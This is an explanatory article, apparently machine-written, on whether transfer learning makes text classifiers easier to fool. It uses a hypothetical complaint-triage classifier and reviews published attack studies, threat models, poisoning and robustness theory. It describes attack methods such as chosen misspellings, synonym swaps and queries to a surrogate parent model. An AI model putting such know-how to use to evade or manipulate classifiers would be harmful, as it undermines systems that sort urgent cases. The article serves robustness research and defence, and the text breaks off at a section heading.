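# Adversarial robustness of text models transferred to domains with little labelled data

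## Transfer, scarce labels and adversarial text

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. For a text classifier, which assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, the alteration may be a misspelt word, a synonym or a reworded sentence that would not mislead a human reader. Developers who need a classifier for a specialised subject or a small language usually use transfer learning, which means training a model on plentiful data from one domain and adapting it to another where data are scarce. It is an open question whether the resulting model is easier to fool than one trained without the data from the first domain.

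Research has tended to treat scarce labels and adversarial text separately. *Transfer learning and robustness for natural language processing* (Jin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis, identifies two situations in which strong language models perform poorly: when training data is scarce and when input is noisy or adversarial. It addresses scarcity with transfer methods and studies fragility through attacks and harder test sets. Both parts of the thesis are relevant to a model that is transferred and then attacked.

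### A complaint classifier

Suppose a health service wants to sort incoming complaints into urgent and routine. Its staff have labelled 800, with 600 for training and 200 for testing. A retailer offers 12,000 product reviews that its staff sorted into the same two classes, counting a review as urgent if the product had hurt someone or might do so. The reviews are the source domain, the data-rich subject, text type or language that knowledge is transferred from. The complaints are the target domain, where the model will be used, and with so few labels they make a low-resource domain. The case is invented, but its training set sizes match those in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025), which used 12,000 source texts and 600 target texts to build classifiers of biased language.

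The service starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. Pretraining needs no human labels because the developer hides words in a huge body of ordinary text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the hidden words well. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on labelled texts. If the service fine-tunes BERT on only the 600 complaints, it gets a directly trained model. If it fine-tunes on the 12,000 reviews first and then on the complaints, it gets a transferred model. It could also apply the review-trained model to complaints without using any target labels, which is zero-shot use. The parent model is the one that the last round of fine-tuning started from, which is plain BERT for the directly trained model and the review-trained model for the transferred one.

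A few hundred labelled examples from the target domain can raise accuracy by a few percentage points. In *Low-Resource Text Classification using Domain-Adversarial Learning*, Grießhaber, Vu and Maucher (2018) trained sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews of electronics, household, beauty and baby products and tested them on reviews of car products. With no labelled car reviews, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 79.7%, depending on the architecture. With 500 labelled car reviews added to the training data, it ranged from 79.3% to 83.2%.

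In domain transfer, the subject and style change, but the language and most of the vocabulary stay the same. Cross-lingual transfer, say from English reviews to Welsh complaints, changes the words themselves. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) describes this as a difference in support, the set of inputs that can occur, and not only in how often each occurs. When Grießhaber and colleagues trained on English Yelp reviews alone and tested on Arabic social media posts with three sentiment classes, accuracy was 35.3% to 42.2%, lower than the 48% from answering "positive" every time. Their word representations for the two languages came from separate training runs, so nothing yet linked an Arabic word to its English counterpart. Multilingual parent models are built largely to provide this link.

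### Changing a complaint without changing its label

Staff might mark this complaint as urgent: "My father has been short of breath since his operation on Monday and nobody has rung us back." Someone could alter individual characters, individual words or the whole sentence.

| Level | Perturbed text |
|---|---|
| Character | My father has been short of braeth since his operation on Monday and nobody has rung us back. |
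| Word | My father has been short of breath since his surgery on Monday and nobody has rung us back. |
| Paraphrase | Nobody has rung us back, though my father has been struggling for breath ever since they operated on him on Monday. |

Each row is a perturbation, a change meant to preserve the correct label. A perturbation is valid if competent readers still give the text its original label, as they surely would for these three. Changing "breath" to "sleep" is also a one-word edit, but being short of sleep after an operation is probably routine, so a model should change its answer.

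Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced the widely used attack TextFooler, asked that human readers classify the altered text as before, that it mean the same, and that it read naturally. The condition their algorithm actually enforces is weaker. For an original text $X$, a model $F$ and an altered text $X_{\text{adv}}$, it requires

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

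where Sim is a similarity score that software computes and $\epsilon$ is a chosen minimum. No human label appears in the formula. A text that passes the test is adversarial in the sense that someone chose it because it makes the model change its answer; whether the new answer is an error still depends on a reader.

The damage a perturbation does depends on its linguistic level and on the language. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five Arabic and multilingual models that they had fine-tuned on tweets. Inserting diacritics, the small vowel signs of Arabic script, reduced some models' accuracy by 92%. Tampering with conjunctions reduced it by up to 58%, and paraphrasing by 76% on average. The raw tweets contained no diacritics, so the 92% drop may be due more to unfamiliar symbols than to any subtlety in the attack.

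### Noise, shift and search

A complaint may contain "braeth" because someone mistyped it on a phone, or because an attacker tried forty misspellings and kept the one that fooled the model. Even though the text is the same, a test that simulates typing errors measures something quite different from a test that searches for misspellings that fool the model.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a model named Jev on text with random keyboard slips, in some runs combined with swapped words, missing accents and lost punctuation. Jev lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy on average. The paper stresses that these errors were not an attack. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019), an adversary chose the edit, and changing one character per text cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. The two experiments differ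 in model, task and year, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to the adversary alone.

Chosen edits do more harm than random ones because an adversary can search for the edits that fool the model. Suppose the complaint has 300 possible versions with one typo, and 3 of them make the classifier answer "routine". A random typo then fools it 1% of the time, while an adversary who can try all 300 fools it every time. Let $S(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of a text $x$ whose correct label is $y$, and let $f$ be the model. A noise test measures how often $f(x') = y$ for an $x'$ drawn at random from $S(x)$. A worst-case test counts the text as correct only if $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $S(x)$, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed accuracy under noise over the same set. Real attacks search only part of the set, so accuracy after an attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy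 if all the perturbations in the set are valid. A better search might lower the measured accuracy.

The search helps an attacker because some words affect the model's prediction more than others. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that typos in informative words do more damage than typos elsewhere, so an attacker would misspell "breath" well before "Monday". A fixed list of edits does not target the informative words. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, applied preset character swaps, stray spaces and a friendly closing phrase to a handful of spam messages, and none of the examples they display flipped to "not spam". They correctly describe this as a limited robustness check, not an attack.

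In natural domain shift, unaltered texts come from a different population than the training data, such as complaints instead of reviews, or next winter's complaints about an illness that nobody mentioned this year. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates such shifts from synthetic ones, including attacks, because synthetic tests are useful for diagnosis but do not show how models perform in real-world settings. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) unifies them, treating perturbed text as a sample from a slightly shifted distribution around the original. Grouping the two kinds of shift under one definition does not mean that robustness to one predicts robustness to the other. Wang and colleagues cite work on images in which robustness to synthetic shifts brought little or no improvement under natural ones, and they consider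 the link underexplored for text.

### What the adversary knows

A firm that writes complaints for clients might alter the texts so that a classifier puts them at the front of the queue. This is an evasion attack because the firm alters texts only after the classifier has been trained. The firm's chance of success depends on what it knows about the classifier.

An attacker may know only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this the black-box setting in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and distinguishes attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who receive only the final label. Scores help a good deal because they show whether an edit has moved the model closer to a mistake. TextFooler, an attack that uses these scores, reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews of about 20 words from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries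 per review.

The firm may instead know the parent model. Many parent models are public, so the firm can download a copy, craft texts that fool it, and send those texts to the health service. This works to the extent that text crafted to fool one model also fools another, a property called adversarial transferability. Transfer learning, despite the similar name, refers to carrying knowledge over between domains. NIST classifies attacks that use this kind of partial knowledge as grey-box attacks.

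Or the firm may have all the weights of the finished classifier. It can then calculate which words the output depends on most, without probing for them. Few outsiders have this access, but NIST studies this white-box setting mainly because it tests a system against a worst-case adversary.

### Three measures

Turbal and colleagues report three numbers for every model, and they are enough for most purposes. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test texts that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of those initially correct predictions that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still labels correctly afterwards. Any two fix the third:

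$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

To see why, suppose the model gets $C$ of $N$ texts right and the attack flips $K$ of those. The texts the model initially got wrong stay wrong, so its accuracy under attack is $(C-K)/N$, which equals $C/N \times (1 - K/C)$.

Suppose the complaint classifier labels 160 of its 200 test complaints correctly and an attack flips 64 of those 160. Clean accuracy is 160/200, or 80%, and the attack success rate is 64/160, or 40%. Accuracy under attack is 96/200, or 48%, which equals 0.80 × 0.60. Dividing the 64 flips by all 200 complaints gives the drop in accuracy, 32 percentage points, rather than the attack success rate.

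A transferred model can look better than, worse than or about the same as a directly trained one, depending on which measure is reported. In one of Turbal and colleagues' comparisons, on detecting gender bias, the medium-sized version of the language model GPT-2 had a clean accuracy of 74.3% when directly trained and 80.6% when transferred. Its attack success rate also rose, from 45.2% to 49.1%, while its accuracy under attack barely changed, from 40.8% to 41.0%. The attack overturned a larger share of the transferred model's correct answers, but that model had more of them to begin with, so a user under attack would have received about as many correct answers from either version.

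### The other "adversarial"

The domain-adversarial training in Grießhaber and colleagues' paper is meant to help a model transfer between domains, not to defend it against attacks, although the paper's title contains both "low-resource" and "adversarial". The network has a feature extractor, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and a label predictor, which derives the class from them. A domain discriminator uses the same numbers to predict which domain the text came from. During training, the discriminator's error signal reaches the extractor with its sign reversed, which pushes the extractor towards features that make the domain hard to predict. For the health service, the ideal features would indicate urgency but not whether the text was a review or a complaint.

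Domain-adversarial training can work well for transfer. With 500 labelled car reviews, it raised the accuracy of a convolutional network from 80.6% to 88.8%. But both figures measure accuracy on unaltered text, and the experiments included no attack. The "adversary" is the discriminator, which never alters a word. Nothing in the procedure requires "short of breath" and "short of braeth" to produce similar features, since both come from complaints and the discriminator isn't trained to tell them apart. Adversarial training instead uses perturbed inputs chosen to raise the model's loss, the penalty for wrong outputs. Domain-adversarial training might make a model more or less robust, and measuring the effect requires attacking the finished model.

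### Why clean accuracy often stands alone

Researchers neglect adversarial attacks partly out of habit. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) classified the 461 papers presented orally at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of these, 38.8% evaluated only with accuracy or F1, a related score, and 6.1% contributed on more than one of four further dimensions: multilinguality, fairness, efficiency and interpretability. Researchers who worked on additional languages typically measured only accuracy. The count is five years old and did not cover robustness, so it is evidence of the habit but not of the neglect of attacks itself. For Arabic, however, Alajmi and colleagues still describe adversarial robustness as "very understudied" in 2026.

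*destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, reports that attacks designed for English depend on synonym dictionaries, large paraphrase collections and strong sentence encoders, which are scarce or unavailable in most languages. The paper also found almost no results on defences in earlier Bangla work. Someone must also read the perturbed texts to check whether their labels still apply. In the health service, the people competent to judge whether a reworded complaint is still urgent had time to label only 800 complaints.

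A clean accuracy of 80% on the 200 test complaints therefore rests on three assumptions. The first is that the labels are correct, though a clerk may have mistakenly marked some urgent complaints as routine in the training or test set. The second is that complainants write honestly, with no more slips than the test complaints contain and no edits meant to mislead. The third is that the training data come only from the intended sources. The service did not collect the 12,000 reviews or the text used to pretrain its model, so an attacker could have added altered examples to either and influenced the classifier before any complaints arrived. NIST classes this as poisoning.

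## Why transfer to a small domain might weaken or strengthen a model

Training on the 12,000 reviews could make the complaint classifier easier or harder to fool, even if nobody has tampered with the reviews. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, mostly in work on images. Some concern the effects of having only 600 labelled complaints to learn from, and others concern what the model retains from the reviews. Scarcity alone can't explain a difference between the transferred model and the directly trained one, because both learn from the same 600 complaints.

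### Robustness may need more labels than accuracy

A classifier might need more examples to withstand altered inputs than to label unaltered ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple artificial distribution. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A fair coin decides the label $y$, and the input is then a noisy copy of that class's centre:

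$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\theta^*, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta^*\|_2 = \sqrt{d}.$$

The positive class has its centre at $\theta^*$ and the negative class at $-\theta^*$. Each coordinate gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner doesn't know $\theta^*$, but can estimate it from $n$ labelled examples by flipping the sign of the negative ones and averaging:

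$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\,\langle \hat{w}, x\rangle.$$

One example can be enough for accuracy, even though it is a very poor estimate of any single coordinate. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 5$, and let every coordinate of $\theta^*$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The noise is five times the signal, so one example gives the right sign for only about 58% of the coordinates. But the classifier adds up 10,000 of these weak clues. The inner product of $\hat{w}$ with $\theta^*$ is about $d$, and the length of $\hat{w}$ is about $\sqrt{d + \sigma^2 d/n}$. If we rescale $\hat{w}$ to length 1, the score of a new input, counted as positive when it falls on the correct side, therefore averages

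$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}}$$

with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For $n = 1$ the average is 19.6 and the standard deviation is 5, so the classifier errs roughly once in 20,000 inputs. The ratio of the two is close to $\sqrt{d}/\sigma^2$, which stays constant if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is that if $\sigma \leq c\,d^{1/4}$ for a certain constant $c$, one example gives an error of at most 1% with high probability.

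If an adversary can shift every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the most damaging shift pushes each one against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, or 80. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, at most a twentieth of the noise already in each coordinate, the score falls by 20. That cancels the average score of 19.6, so the classifier is right only about half the time.

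More examples make the estimate better and raise the score. With three examples it averages about 33, and enough remains after the attack to keep the error below 1%. Three is not many, but the number grows with the dimension. By the same calculation, with $d$ at 100 million and $\sigma$ at 50, one example still suffices for accuracy while robustness takes about 120. In general, Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1%, with high probability, if

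$$n \geq \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for } \varepsilon \leq \tfrac14 d^{-1/4},\\ c'\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} & \text{for } \tfrac14 d^{-1/4} \leq \varepsilon \leq \tfrac14. \end{cases}$$

They also proved that no cleverer method could do much better. If $\sigma$ is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, $\theta^*$ is itself a random Gaussian vector and

$$n \leq c''\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$, which is practically a coin toss. After so few examples, the best estimate of the centre is so close to zero that every coordinate is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The adversary can subtract this estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. As far as the learner can tell from its examples, both classes then have the same distribution.

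Much of this does not carry over to text, because an attacker replaces a few words of a complaint completely and can't shift every word by a quarter of a unit. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model with discrete inputs, where each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers still need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. A spelling corrector that turns "braeth" back into "breath" does something similar. Replacing "operation" with "surgery" is more like flipping whole coordinates, a change of 2, which rounding can't undo. So we can't use either theorem to work out how many labelled complaints the health service would need to train a model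 that withstands synonym swaps.

The evidence from real data comes from images. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network fitted its training images even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one. On a much larger set of house-number photographs, accuracy without an attack levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. A text model would support the hypothesis if it showed the same pattern as its target set grew. However, the health service fine-tunes on unaltered complaints, and adding more of those might not improve robustness the way adding images did in adversarial training.

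The lower bound also assumes that the algorithm must work for nearly any $\theta^*$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about the true $\theta^*$ could avoid the bound. Pretraining and the reviews both supply prior information, so on this argument the transferred model should, if anything, have the advantage.

### Fragile features from the parent

The reviews might teach the classifier cues that predict urgency well but disappear after a small edit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted perturbations, a feature is useful if, for some $\rho > 0$,

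$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho,$$

and robustly useful if, for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case correlation with the label is negative.

Suppose $f$ is $+1$ when a complaint contains a correctly spelt symptom word and $-1$ otherwise. Urgent and routine complaints are equally common, and $f$ matches the label $y$ in 80% of each. Its usefulness, the average of $yf$, is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. An attacker who may misspell one word per complaint can remove the symptom word from every urgent complaint, assuming none contains two, but can't create one in a routine complaint. The average of $yf$ drops to $-1$ for urgent complaints and stays at 0.6 for routine ones, so the overall average is $-0.2$. Ordinary training favours useful features whether or not they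 withstand attack, so a classifier will rely on this one.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that image classifiers do learn such features. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for another class, then labelled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new model on these images and tested it on normal ones. Its accuracy was 63.3% when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, so that what a person could see consistently pointed to the wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and a normally trained model reached 95.3%. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. The experiment also suggests why one adversarial input often fools several models, since models trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

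Researchers still dispute what these features are, again mainly for images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose. A comparable case in text would be "breath", a meaningful sign of urgency that one typo can hide. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a model could learn good general representations from non-robust features alone. If these features were useful only for the classification task that produced them, a parent model would transfer fewer of them to a new task.

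In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) attacked text classifiers built on BERT and on GloVe, an older public model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. They exploited "unintended features", which help a classifier predict labels but aren't what the task is about. One such feature in a BERT-based fake-news detector was article length, and shortening real news articles made the detector label 78% of them fake. Pal and Tople conclude that transfer makes models more susceptible, because their attacks succeeded more often than earlier attacks on models without transfer. But the attacks differed as well as the models, so transfer may not explain the higher success rate. They also acknowledge that a classifier may learn an unintended feature from its own training data, so the result doesn't show that the length cue came from BERT.

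Fine-tuning on 600 complaints may not be enough to unlearn a bad cue from the reviews. If the cue also predicts urgency among complaints, unaltered complaints provide no training signal against it, however many there are. The size of the target set matters when the cue has stopped working. Suppose a word that signalled urgency in reviews appears in 2% of complaints and means nothing there. The training set then contains 12 such complaints, and chance alone will split them between urgent and non-urgent at least as unevenly as nine to three about 15% of the time, so a useless cue could easily look useful. With 12,000 complaints, the word would appear in 240, and an equally lopsided split would be extremely unlikely.

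If the transferred model inherits weaknesses from its review-trained parent, text that fools the parent should fool it more often than an equally accurate model trained directly.

### A boundary that few examples leave loose

A small target set may also leave much of the decision boundary between urgent and routine complaints undetermined. The standard version of BERT represents a text as 768 numbers, and a final layer gives each number a weight. If the service trains only this layer, 600 complaints place at most 600 constraints on the 768 weights, so the weights could change in at least 168 independent directions without affecting the score of any training complaint. An edit that moves a complaint's representation in one of these directions can change its score in a way that the training data did not constrain.

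Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights, doesn't move the final layer's weights in directions that the training data don't constrain, so the weights keep their random starting values in those directions. Those values are usually small, so the harm may be small too. When the service fine-tunes all of BERT, it adjusts over 100 million weights with the same 600 complaints, making it much harder to predict how the model will treat unfamiliar text.

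A related danger is overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that occur only by chance in its training texts. *ROSE* (2022) describes a fine-tuning method for language models that filters out weight updates likely to make the model overfit or rely on superficial cues, and reports that this improves adversarial robustness. The result fits the idea that such updates make a model fragile. But a model that skips some updates probably also stays closer to its parent, so the gain might come from preserving what the parent had learned.

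A loose boundary weakens the directly trained model at least as much as the transferred one. The transferred model starts from weights already constrained by 12,000 reviews, which should help if reviews and complaints describe danger in much the same way. If they don't, training on the reviews may have set the boundary firmly in the wrong place.

The service could tell a loose boundary from an inherited feature by fine-tuning the same parent several times, with different random seeds and different subsets of the complaints. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial inputs that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Text that exploits a bug should fool one of the fine-tuned models but often fail against another, while text that exploits an inherited feature should fool most of them.

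### Fine-tuning may erase robust features

Fine-tuning may cause a model to lose robust features it inherited from its parent. A model pretrained on a large body of text has probably seen "surgery" and "operation" used in similar ways. If the 600 complaints contain only "operation", fine-tuning may tie urgency to that word and weaken its connection to "surgery". *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues more generally that fine-tuning moves a model steadily away from its parent, so the model makes less use of what the parent had captured. According to the paper, adversarial training should make this worse, because perturbed texts are unlike the pretraining text and pull the weights further away.

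In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary image model, pretrained on 14 million pictures, and tracked its robustness by attacking it every 50 steps in the early stages. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, robustness rose to about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within the first 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the model learning fragile features from the new data, though forgetting would also produce it. Their fine-tuning sets held 10,000 to 60,000 images. Three passes through 600 complaints in batches of 32 take only 57 steps, so the service might finish training before any decline began, although step counts from an image model are a rough guide at best.

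If fine-tuning erases robust features, freezing the parent and training only a new final layer should preserve them. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) tested this on adversarially trained image models in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*. With a parent trained on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 42.2% when the parent was frozen and 3.9% after full fine-tuning, even though full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2%. With a parent trained on ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs, accuracy under attack was only 15.8% when the parent was frozen but 38.4% after full fine-tuning. So there may be little worth preserving if the parent's robustness doesn't extend to the new domain.

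### Broad source data may supply sturdier features

The 12,000 reviews probably contain many more ways of describing harm than the 600 complaints do, which could make a classifier less dependent on any one word. Suppose a classifier calls a complaint urgent if it scores at least 2 points. If it gives 3 points to "breath" and none to anything else, one typo in that word is enough to fool it. If it gives 1 point each to "short", "breath" and "operation", an attacker has to hide two of them. But varied data don't guarantee that the classifier will spread its points across several words. If one word predicts urgency extremely well in reviews, more reviews may only increase the classifier's reliance on it.

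Li and colleagues suggest another reason transfer might help. Attacks on the finished model exploit patterns in the target data, so features learned from other data may be harder to attack. The early rise in robustness in their experiments fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. A model with a new, untrained final layer classifies few images correctly with or without an attack, so its accuracy under attack would almost certainly rise from that starting point anyway.

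Nern and colleagues offer something firmer, a proof that a sturdy representation limits the damage an attack can do. They write the model as $f(x) = W g(x)$, where $g$ turns an input into a list of numbers and $W$ is the weight matrix of the final layer. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the expected loss on unaltered inputs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the expected loss under the worst perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$. For $n$ independently drawn inputs, with probability at least $1-\rho$,

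$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\leq\; L(W)\, C_1\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

The average in the middle is the adversarial sensitivity score, which measures how far an attack can move the representation. $L(W)$ measures the size of the final layer's weights; for the usual classification loss, it is the length of the longest row of $W$. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds $C_2$ and never changes by more than $C_1$ times the change in the model's output. The model must also be fixed before the $n$ inputs are drawn, so its training texts cannot be reused as those inputs.

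A perturbation changes the output by $W(g(x+\delta) - g(x))$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change to the size of the weights times the movement of the representation. The assumption about the loss turns this into a limit on the loss. The final term accounts for measuring only $n$ inputs. With the 200 test complaints and $\rho = 0.05$, it is large, at about a tenth of the largest possible loss. But the right-hand side doesn't depend on labels, so the service could also measure sensitivity on unlabelled complaints.

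A second theorem covers single inputs. Suppose the model gives class $y$ the highest score on $x$. For every other class $j$, let $m_j$ be the score of $y$ minus the score of $j$, and let $r_j$ be the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, which are rows of $W$. If no permitted perturbation moves the representation further than the smallest ratio $m_j / r_j$, then none changes the prediction.

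If "urgent" scores 3 points higher than "routine" and the difference between their weight vectors has length 1.5, the ratio is 2. A typo that moves the representation by less than 2 can't change the answer, but one that moves it by 2.5 might, depending on the direction. A fragile representation therefore does not prove that the classifier is fragile.

Both results held in Nern and colleagues' image experiments, but loosely. Across six pairings of parent and task, the sensitivity score was between about 12 and 55 times the rescaled loss increase it is meant to limit. Every image that met the single-input condition was robust, but many robust images did not meet it. The CIFAR-100 parent applied to CIFAR-10 classified 42.2% of images correctly under attack, but only 13.4% of images met the condition according to one of the paper's tables, and 11.3% according to another.

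A parent can also be robust in its own domain but fragile in the one it is transferred to. The ImageNet parent had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. With this parent frozen, accuracy on the clothing pictures fell from 87% to 0% under attack. The health service would therefore learn little from finding that its parent is robust on reviews. It should measure how far edits move the representations of complaints.

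The experiments used only images, but each step of the argument for the bound still works for text if we replace the maximum over small shifts with a maximum over a finite list of permitted versions of a complaint. In practice, the difficulty is that the bound describes the finished model. If the service fine-tunes all of BERT, $g$ changes too, and a sensitivity score measured beforehand no longer applies. Nern and colleagues found that the earlier score did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning.

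### Predictions that separate the hypotheses

Several of these mechanisms could act on the same model. A high attack success rate alone is consistent with almost all of those that would weaken it, so the observations in the table are more useful for distinguishing between the mechanisms.

| Hypothesis | Observation in favour | Observation against | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness needs more labels than accuracy | As target labels increase, clean accuracy levels off while accuracy under attack keeps rising | Both level off at the same number of labels | Proof for artificial data; image experiments |
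| The parent passes on fragile features | Text that fools the review-trained parent fools the transferred model more often than an equally accurate directly trained model | It fools both models equally often | Image experiments; text attacks without a controlled comparison |
| Few labels leave the boundary loose | Text that fools one fine-tuning run often fails against a run with another seed or subset | The same text fools nearly every run | Mostly reasoning; one fine-tuning method for text |
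| Fine-tuning erases robust features | Robustness falls during fine-tuning, and keeping the model close to its parent prevents the fall | A frozen parent gives no more robustness than full fine-tuning | An argument about text; mixed results on images |
| Broad source data supply sturdier features | Valid edits to complaints move the transferred model's representations less, relative to its margin between classes, and its attack success rate is lower | Its representations move as much or more, and its attack success rate is no lower | A one-way proof; image experiments |

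## What experiments found when they compared transferred models with others

Turbal and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the health service's choice. They built transferred and directly trained classifiers from the same pretrained models and attacked both. In most comparisons, the transferred classifier was easier to fool. A study of small languages seems to have found the opposite, but its transferred models were probably tested less severely.

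### Twelve thousand texts from a neighbouring subject

Turbal and colleagues took three sets of texts from one collection, labelled for gender bias, political bias and hate speech, and used each in turn as the target domain. For each target, they fine-tuned one version of a model directly on 600 texts. They also made two transferred versions, each trained first for one pass on 12,000 texts from one of the other two sets. They attacked every version with TextFooler and A2T. Both attacks replace words with similar ones, but A2T uses the model's weights to choose which words to change. Three targets, two sources for each and two attacks give 12 comparisons per model.

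On gender bias, the smallest GPT-2 had an attack success rate of 39.7% when directly trained and 47.8% when transferred, averaged over both attacks and both sources. (The paper's text wrongly gives the dataset as hate speech.) Clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1% with transfer, but accuracy under attack fell from 46.0% to 41.3%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have chosen the transferred model.

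The table shows the results for all ten models, with changes averaged over the three targets. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that was pretrained differently. For the three models marked LoRA, Turbal and colleagues trained a small set of added weights and left the parent model's weights unchanged.

| Model | Parameters | Comparisons in which attack success rose, out of 12 | Average change in attack success rate (points) | Average change in accuracy under attack (points) |
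|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 10 | +4.9 | −3.0 |
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | 11 | +4.8 | −1.9 |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 6 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| GPT-2-xl (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 9 | +2.6 | −2.1 |
| BERT | 110 million | 11 | +6.4 | −4.8 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 9 | +1.6 | −0.4 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 12 | +7.6 | −5.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 8 | +4.1 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 7 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
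| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 5 | −1.2 | +0.7 |

Transfer raised the attack success rate in 73% of comparisons overall, ranging from 41.7% for Phi-2 to 100% for RoBERTa. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and target, it raised the attack success rate by 3.2 points and clean accuracy by only 0.7, so accuracy under attack fell by 2.1. For RoBERTa, the extra 12,000 texts raised clean accuracy by only 0.1 points on average and made the model noticeably easier to fool.

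The paper reports these changes relative to the starting value, which makes them look larger. For example, when GPT-2 moved from political bias to gender bias, A2T's success rate rose from 16.4% to 29.8%, an increase of 13 percentage points that the paper gives as 82%. Relative changes are largest where the attack had a low success rate to begin with, so they make A2T's effects look bigger than TextFooler's.

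Whether transfer makes a model more or less vulnerable can depend on the attack. When GPT-2-large was transferred from hate speech to gender bias, A2T's success rate rose from 25.4% to 33.0%, but TextFooler's fell from 66.7% to 64.1%. When it was transferred from hate speech to political bias, A2T's success rate fell from 31.1% to 28.5%, while TextFooler's rose from 54.8% to 59.7%. Across all ten models, A2T succeeded more often against the transferred version in 48 of 60 comparisons, and TextFooler in 40 of 60. The paper's summary table averages the two attacks, which hides these differences.

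### How much of the difference is due to transfer

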